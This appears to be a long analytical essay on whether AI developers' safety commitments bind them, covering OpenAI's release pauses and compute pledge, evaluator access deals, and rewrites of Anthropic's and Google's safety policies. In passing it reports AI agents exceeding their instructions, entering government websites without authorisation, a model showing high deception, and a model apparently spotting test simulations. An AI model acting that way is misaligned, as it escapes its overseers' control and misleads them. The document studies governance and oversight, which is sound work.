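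OpenAI probably did not break the letter of its framework. The system card it published that August rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion and "low" in the other risk categories, and the framework at the time allowed the release of models rated medium or below. But the framework set no minimum time for testing. Staff could still make a recommendation, but the people who set the release date decided how much staff could learn first. For anyone drafting a commitment, it may be more useful to specify when the testing period starts than to add another layer of review.

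### What OpenAI held back in 2026

OpenAI also announced on 18 August 2026 that it was slowing the development of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as reasons the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare models for release, and put its largest training run on hold, according to Constantin. It also made a new monitoring system mandatory for its most capable training runs. The system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to the computing cost.

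On 1 September the company concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model the company has designated Critical. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

The framework called for something like this pause, since it requires safeguards during development at the Critical level. In that respect the commitment worked. But OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. When it announced the rewrite in August 2026, it already had evidence that a model might have reached the Critical level.

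A second pause followed in late September, after OpenAI had disclosed cases in which its agents exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company stopped training its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Only OpenAI can say whether it has met this public condition.

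About a week later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its actions.

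In news coverage, Ray wrote that OpenAI would not release the model, while the Associated Press called the decision a delay. Both are partly right. OpenAI cancelled this version but planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, as Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

It is harder to establish who made the decision. Jain explained it in public, and the Associated Press attributes it to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised. But under the Preparedness Framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated, and neither the Associated Press nor Jackson reports which of them made it or whether the board was involved. Most likely, safety staff objected and management agreed with them. If so, the case is good evidence that the staff had influence, but it does not show what would have happened if management had disagreed.

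The decision was probably costly for OpenAI. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expects cynics to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that no private company should be the one to make it, because a rival may choose differently under the same pressure.

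Jackson also cites a then-recent report from the UK's AI Security Institute that the predecessor already on sale, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so it is unclear how far this result applies to real use. Still, a new model can be safer than its predecessor and remain unsafe, so a developer that commits to "the bar" should publish what the bar is.

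### How to tell a veto from advice

The quickest way to test a review body's power is to check whether the developer's framework explains what happens when the body refuses. Many frameworks describe at length what the body receives, considers and discusses but omit this, which makes the body advisory. OpenAI's framework is unusually explicit that leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group.

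The verb used to describe a body's role is a good guide to its power. A body that "reviews", "recommends", "provides input", "has visibility" or "is briefed" cannot stop anything by itself. If the company needs a body's approval before it can act, the body has a veto. A body that "may reverse" a decision has less power than one with a veto, because the decision takes effect unless the body intervenes. The power to reverse a release can be enough for a model that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can withdraw it, but it is of little use once the company has published the model's weights for anyone to download.

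It also matters who decides whether the veto applies, as with the "major role" condition in Anthropic's policy. A trigger that outsiders can observe, such as a test score or the release of any new model, is harder to avoid.

Passive sentences in a company's documents deserve suspicion because they can omit who decides. "The model may be approved" could mean that the board approves it or that a product manager does. A reader can check by trying to rewrite the sentence with the decision-maker as its subject. If the document doesn't identify one, the company has not committed itself on who decides.

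The last thing to check is whether the engineer who switches the model on has to see the approval first, which Microsoft's staff evidently did not have to do in 2022.

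## Who controls the computing power, staff and access a promise needs

A review body can make little use of a right to refuse a release if it cannot find out what the model does. To find out, it needs compute for tests, people to run them, and access to the model and its training records. Someone outside the safety team usually allocates these resources, so the team can promise only to request them.

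The promise can fail even if everyone acts in good faith. An executive who allocates chips gets many requests with deadlines, such as a product launch in May. Safety research that may produce results in three years can nearly always wait another quarter. If the promise covers several years, no single refusal to provide chips breaks it, and each refusal may be sensible by itself.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

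In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then chief scientist and a board member, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. OpenAI called the team its main research bet but said it expected many other teams to contribute.

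Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI gave the team far less than 20% in its regular quarterly compute budgets. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but the sources said that higher-ups routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

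The team still had about 25 members when it closed. It had published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas. After resigning, Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other directors to dismiss Altman, the staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, a four-year promise depended on one man's standing with his colleagues, but if the shortage existed from the start, the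 team could not get its compute even with a board member leading it.

According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

OpenAI gave a different account in a 2024 letter to US senators. It wrote that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It said that it had always intended this compute for safety work across the company and that it was still upholding the commitment. Altman said the same in public.

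The original announcement partly supports OpenAI, since it did mention other teams. But its stated purpose was narrower than "AI safety", a term that could include filters for a chatbot already on sale. The senators had asked about 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, and the company answered about 20% of what it "had secured" by July 2023, without pointing out the difference or giving any amounts. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI can still keep the literal promise.

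### What 20% could have meant

According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the total in the fourth year.

Suppose, for example, that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computation a year, and that the company's total supply then doubled every year. The table shows how the safety effort's compute would differ under three readings, with its share of each year's supply in brackets.

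| Year | Total supply | 20 units spread over four years | 20 units every year | 20% of each year's supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2 | 200 | 5 (2.5%) | 20 (10%) | 40 (20%) |
| 3 | 400 | 5 (1.3%) | 20 (5%) | 80 (20%) |
| 4 | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (2.5%) | 160 (20%) |
| Total | 1,500 | 20 (1.3%) | 80 (5.3%) | 300 (20%) |

The most generous reading gives fifteen times as much as the least generous. The words "secured to date" fix the base in July 2023, which rules out the most generous reading. The choice between the other two is harder. A company can use secured chips year after year, so a fifth of them for four years (80 units) is arguably the more natural meaning, but an executive short of chips would prefer the 20-unit reading.

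If OpenAI was supposed to spread the compute evenly, the team should have had about 5% of the first year's supply, so the 1% to 2% reported by The New Yorker falls short of even the smallest promise. If OpenAI instead planned to provide one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth, the team's 1% would have been on schedule, and the 17 units would be only about 2% of the fourth year's supply. A company could therefore keep this promise in full without ever giving safety research much more than 2% of its compute.

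The age of the hardware matters too. Suppose a company has 50 old chips and 50 new ones, and each new chip does four times as much work as an old one. A team that gets 20 of the old chips has 20% of the chips but only 8% of the computing power.

An investor can also control resources a company has promised. Tech Brew describes one case from notes Dario Amodei kept while working at OpenAI. Amodei had pressed for a clause in the company's charter under which OpenAI would stop competing with a rival that was closer to building human-level AI safely, and would give the rival its resources. As Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI closed, Amodei found that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. OpenAI could then keep this promise only with Microsoft's consent.

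OpenAI has since found a better way to allocate compute to one safety measure. The monitoring system it made mandatory in August 2026 presumably draws on each training run's own budget, so the researchers who want the run have to find the compute for monitoring, and the safety team doesn't have to request it.

### Who assigns and dismisses the staff

Management can also remove staff from a safety team. OpenAI reportedly closed its preparedness team at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, though the company denies this. According to Constantin's summary of the Financial Times report for The Next Web, senior staff in existing teams took over subjects such as biological risk and cyberattacks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sells shares to the public.

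After the article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

Nobody disputes that different people are now responsible for different subjects. The disagreement is largely about whether they still form a team. For the Preparedness Framework, it matters more whether one person sees all the results and can insist on more staff or more time for tests. Constantin's article concluded that no single team had a complete view any more. OpenAI's reply implies that Jain has one, but doesn't specify how many people Jain can hire or how much compute Jain can use.

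In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak, however, said the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, even though talking to METR was part of the job.

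In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answer each allegation. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. They write that the company was still developing its policies for such an investigation, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. By their account, Balesni discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She later asked the IT department to end her access, but it did not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny that they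 leaked an article about new, harder-to-monitor model designs to The Information, a technology news site.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. The researchers give much more detail than the company, but an employer often has good reasons not to discuss former staff in public.

Other safety promises depended on work that the three were doing. Korbak worked with METR, Balesni worked with rival companies, and Wang helped to lead OpenAI's programme of safety cases. OpenAI could remove all three without changing any published commitment. They fear that their former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or work with outsiders, because conduct that was normal one month had become grounds for dismissal the next. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. Such rules would also help OpenAI, because it could then identify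 the rule that a dismissed employee had broken.

### What "employee-like" access turned out to mean

An outside evaluator depends on the developer even more than an internal team does. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text before METR published it in June 2026.

In September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge at length. Under it, the evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. On 12 September Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

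Neither phrase is defined. An employee of a technology company can usually read internal message channels, look through shared documents and ask any colleague questions. An outsider can be certain of this access only if the contract provides for it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and colleagues, published that month, recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports from evaluators at least quarterly, and clear routes, set up by developers, for escalating disagreements. OpenAI published its own principles at about the same time. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, they include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

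OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, introduced pilots on quite different terms with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors get access to some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as model checkpoints, source code and training data, "based on what each evaluation needs".

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has the broadest questions. Six of its staff are to work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They plan to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, in tests and in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such an attempt.

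METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work but is still useful.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has the shortest pilot, which runs for six weeks from early December. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can review selected alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. Transluce describes this access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides on any request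 for more access. Transluce may not publish results about unreleased models.

Critics have focused on the rules for talking to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also says that no assessor can read OpenAI's staff messages on Slack.

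Under a further rule, Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish the fact independently. This protects readers from gossip and the company from an employee's careless remark. A worried engineer can tell an assessor where to look, but the assessor then needs enough access to find the evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can still disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

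OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive research tools and models.

The disagreement had grown by early December. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite result.

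The pilots fall well short of the employee-like access Altman promised. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that they satisfy the White House accord of September 2026, which calls for an outside auditor, and notes that OpenAI's announcement cited the accord but did not mention Altman's promise. Altman set no date for employee-like access, so OpenAI can present the pilots as a first step. Transluce expects broader and deeper access in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

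### The terms that Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic began its own programme a month earlier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a six-member team from METR. Anthropic supplies the team's computers and workspace. The team can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes about its safety but can require redactions, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

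| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| What assessors can see | Internal tools and systems, nearly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Selected models, training data and records for agreed questions | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| What they can publish | Risk assessments, after redactions | Two reports, after redactions, with limits on what employees told them | One report, after redactions, on released models only |

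METR's first major report under close access showed how much the right to redact can matter. The evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from 12 August, starting before the October announcement, and together worked roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

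METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and its terms allowed it to disclose the redactions and how far its findings depended on the missing material. The report includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

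Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK's House of Commons, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. The reason deserves some weight, since a public account of how to accelerate AI research would help every rival. But Anthropic decides how to make that trade-off and also benefits commercially from secrecy.

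Gyges rejects the arrangement as a check on Anthropic, arguing that METR has too few staff and that some have close social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR discloses. Gyges's more basic complaint is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. This is a fair objection to Amodei's comparison of METR to a bank supervisor, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. But Gyges probably goes too far in treating the access as worthless. METR published an estimate that prompted a parliamentary inquiry, and outsiders would notice if Anthropic ended the arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

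### What to ask for

Anyone who relies on a promise of resources should ask first for a budget line. For compute, it should give an amount of computation on a specified type of chip, or a percentage of a stated total, for each quarter. An accountant could check a promise of "at least 10% of the computation available to our researchers in each quarter of 2027". For an outside assessment, the equivalent is a list of the systems, records and groups of employees that the assessor can reach without asking again.

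The budget line also needs a named owner who can spend it without asking executives for each allocation. Otherwise, it is only an estimate of what the team will get. Sutskever and Leike led the Superalignment team, but McGrew, Murati and others decided whether it got more chips.

An allocation record would list what the team requested, what it received, who refused the rest and why. If OpenAI had kept such a record and shown it to an auditor, the auditor could have settled much of the argument over the 20% by adding up what the team received. The developer would not need to publish exactly how much computing power it has, because percentages would be enough for most readers. Transluce plans to do something similar for access by reporting which of its requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions.

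The owner should also be able to appeal a refused request to a person or body that took no part in the refusal. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or raise it with the committee directly. The appeal should have a deadline, because waiting a month for an answer would use up most of a six-week assessment.

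## Who can rewrite the promise

A developer can staff and fund a promise for years, then end it by publishing a new version of the document that contains it. How long a promise lasts therefore depends on the rules for changing that document. Some revision is sensible, because the technology changes quickly and early rules can work badly. But anyone relying on a promise needs to know who must approve a change and how much notice everyone else will get.

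### Anthropic's amendment rule

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

The board has to consult the trust about a change but does not need its consent, so it could adopt the change on the same day that every trustee objected. The trust could respond by replacing directors, since it elects a majority of them, but the new text would already be in force. The rule also does not require Anthropic to publish the trust's advice, so outsiders might never hear of the objection.

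The board's role still limits the chief executive, who cannot rewrite the policy alone. However, the two people who propose changes are the ones the policy is meant to restrain. People outside the company may get no warning, since Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect. The amendment rule is also part of the policy, so the board could loosen that rule by the same procedure.

### From a duty to pause to a duty that depends on rivals

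The first RSP, of September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and tied each level to what a model could do. If Anthropic built a model that needed a higher level before the safeguards were ready, it had to pause. The company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

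Version 2.0, of October 2024, widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to regulate. The same version doubled the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic disclosed at the time that it had finished its latest round three days late under the old interval, and said the longer one would prevent rushed work. The explanation is reasonable and the lapse was trivial, but Anthropic did extend the deadline after missing it.

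A more awkward change came on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to stop thieves from stealing model weights. The standard had excluded from its scope only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version also excluded sophisticated insiders acting for themselves. Eight days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards.

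Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that few employees were capable of such a theft, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who later led the rewrite of the policy, gives as a further reason that staff had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even technical employees with authorised access to the weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time the company had. The revision may have been justified, but it also brought the standard closer to what Anthropic could meet by launch day.

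The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 removed the unilateral duty to pause. Anthropic still promised to maintain at least its existing ASL-3 protections, but it moved its more demanding safeguards, such as security against government-backed hackers, into a list of industry-wide recommendations. It promised to delay its own work only in the two situations described earlier, which depend on what rivals are doing. If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

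The table compares the wording. The 2023 text is as Mowshowitz quotes it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | 2023: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | February 2026, on the recommended safeguards: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Insiders whom ASL-3 security need not stop | Before May 2025: "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | From May 2025: "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" |
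| Rivals | October 2024: Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival is "on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent ones | February 2026: Anthropic will delay if it has "clear evidence" of a lead, or "strong evidence" that all its rivals at that level are safe |

The last row matters most. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and could lower it if competitors did not keep up. Anthropic now starts from a lower level and raises it if competitors raise theirs, or if Anthropic is clearly ahead.

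The 2026 text reverses the effect of not knowing what safeguards a rival has. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all close to building a very dangerous model. One rival has strong safeguards, and outsiders don't know what safeguards the other has. The 2024 text required Anthropic to have its own safeguards in place unless it concluded that the second rival lacked them. Under the 2026 text, Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it lacks strong evidence about the second rival. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies.

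The duties to delay also depend on a threshold that Anthropic has defined three times. They apply only to "highly capable" models. In February 2026 that meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities and not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that AI has not crossed the threshold if it only makes up for a slowdown from other causes. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI tools, and the tools keep it at the old speed, then AI has doubled the rate of progress but the threshold is unmet. (A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would cross it anyway.)

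Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". This problem is no longer theoretical. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP. Each change in a threshold's definition matters more as a company gets closer to that threshold.

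One of the 2026 changes strengthened outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required the company only to consult the trust about who would review its Risk Reports. Since 29 April, Anthropic has needed the trust's approval of the reviewer and has had to brief the trust regularly. These new powers let the trust get a second opinion on how Anthropic applies the policy, but they do not let it block amendments.

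### The argument over the dropped pause

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the duty was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

Karnofsky gives more weight to the argument that Anthropic had written rigid rules too early. Staff generally understood the higher safety levels to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

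The thresholds were also hard to apply. Anthropic explained that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, and by the time slower laboratory trials finished, newer models were already available. Karnofsky thinks that a company that stopped work because of such evidence would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm. A company that has to stop when it declares a threshold crossed also has a strong reason not to declare it.

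The case against the change is mostly about trust. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep the promise, but argues that people had relied on that promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company's future decisions. In one public exchange, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, scolded a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger has since explained that he was describing what the conditions were, not predicting that they would never change.

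Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, defends the new policy but concedes much of this. He thinks the original text and many employees' statements presented the commitments as far more ironclad than made sense, and that this was poor judgement. He also accepts that the policy played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety. Karnofsky agrees that the company is responsible for the impression it gave.

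Habryka and Karnofsky both think the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But Habryka thinks a company should face consequences for breaking a promise even when breaking it is correct, because otherwise nobody can rely on the next one. Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a change is bad. That is a good way to judge a policy but a poor way to treat a promise, because a promise is useful only if it holds when the person who made it would prefer something else.

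The texts give the competition argument limited support. In version 3.0, Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses alone while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". The 2024 version already had an exception for that situation, so Anthropic could have kept the duty to pause and used the exception if needed.

Williams and Freund answer that keeping the duty along with the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk to what rivals were already doing, even if that was false. This is a fair worry, but the new policy does not remove the temptation, since Anthropic can still use that argument to go ahead. However, the board and the trust must now approve the Risk Report if the argument plays a major role.

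The argument about rigid rules is stronger. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest level of protection for model weights "currently not possible". A company can hardly keep a promise to provide that protection, but it can keep a promise to stop until the protection becomes possible, as the original policy required. Anthropic removed this requirement when it could see that the requirement might soon apply.

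Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to support it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought the loss was smaller than it looked, and they valued the new Risk Reports. They still think the company could have made more promises that did not depend on what rivals did, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

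On this evidence, the new policy may well be better for safety, but the old one was never binding in the sense used here, because Anthropic always had the right to revise it and the people who could do so were the people it would have stopped. To someone deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's next promise, the fact that the old policy wasn't binding should matter more than whether the new one is better.

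On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly to secure model weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

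Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. It is debatable whether six weeks is long enough, but it is longer than the harshest criticism would have led a reader to expect. The delay also weakens the claim that a company cannot slow down alone without doing itself too much harm, although Anthropic was not entirely alone. OpenAI said publicly the same day that it had taken a similar step, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*.

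Amodei has not changed his mind about the old promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He chose this delay himself and can choose when it ends, so it is good evidence of what Anthropic's leaders want now but weaker evidence of what they would do if they wanted something else.

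### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's board has a smaller role in amendments. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and management decides, as it does for a launch. The board can reverse management's decision, but a change can take effect without the board's approval. That version also stopped tracking persuasion, the only risk category in which GPT-4o had rated above "low".

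OpenAI's clause about rivals, described earlier, also dates from the 2025 version. It is structured more like Anthropic's old policy than its new one, because OpenAI starts with a requirement and must show that the conditions for an exception exist. Under Anthropic's new policy, the company has no duty to delay unless certain conditions are met.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. It expects to keep changing the framework as it learns more about the risks, and nobody outside Google can block a change. Its clause about rivals is the loosest of the three. In the February 2025 version, Google presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Google doesn't specify how many developers must do so or how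 similar their safeguards must be. When Anthropic moved from commitments to industry-wide recommendations in 2026, it came closer to a position Google had held for a year.

A company can also rewrite the purpose its promises are supposed to serve. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had to state its mission in its annual tax filings, and *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) lists the successive versions.

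| Year covered | What the mission statement included |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Helping the world build "safe AI technology", without needing to make a financial return, and sharing plans openly |
| 2020 | The same aims, but no longer the open sharing of plans |
| 2021 | Building general-purpose AI that benefits humanity, and responsibly deploying "safe AI technology" |
| 2022 | The same, except that the AI now "safely benefits humanity" |
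| 2024 | Ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", with no mention of safety or of financial return |

Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University, who first noticed the last change, thinks it will make it harder to hold the boards of OpenAI's foundation and company accountable for safety, because neither mission now mentions safety. OpenAI says the words changed "to serve the same goal", and it still writes about safety elsewhere when discussing its mission.

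The change probably made little difference to any particular decision, because the mission statement was already too general in 2023 to settle whether to release a given model. But the timing is informative, because the promise to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" was dropped around the time investors gained a strong claim to a return. The filing for 2024 came out in November 2025, after OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion on terms that turned the money into debt unless the company restructured.

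### How to trace a rewrite

The first step is to compare the full texts of two versions, because a developer's own summary may leave out the change that matters. In the summary on its website, for example, Anthropic describes the March 2025 RSP as a set of minor updates and lists what it added. Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, but it mentions this only in the changelog inside the policy. Hubinger had cited that commitment in defending the original policy, as evidence that there would always be a next line at which the company had to stop.

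Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for many of its revisions, which is more than most readers will find elsewhere. But as of May 2026, its list of versions had none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which include the two most extensive rewrites. Readers have to compare those versions themselves, and they should look especially at definitions, footnotes and exceptions, since the May 2025 change was to a footnote.

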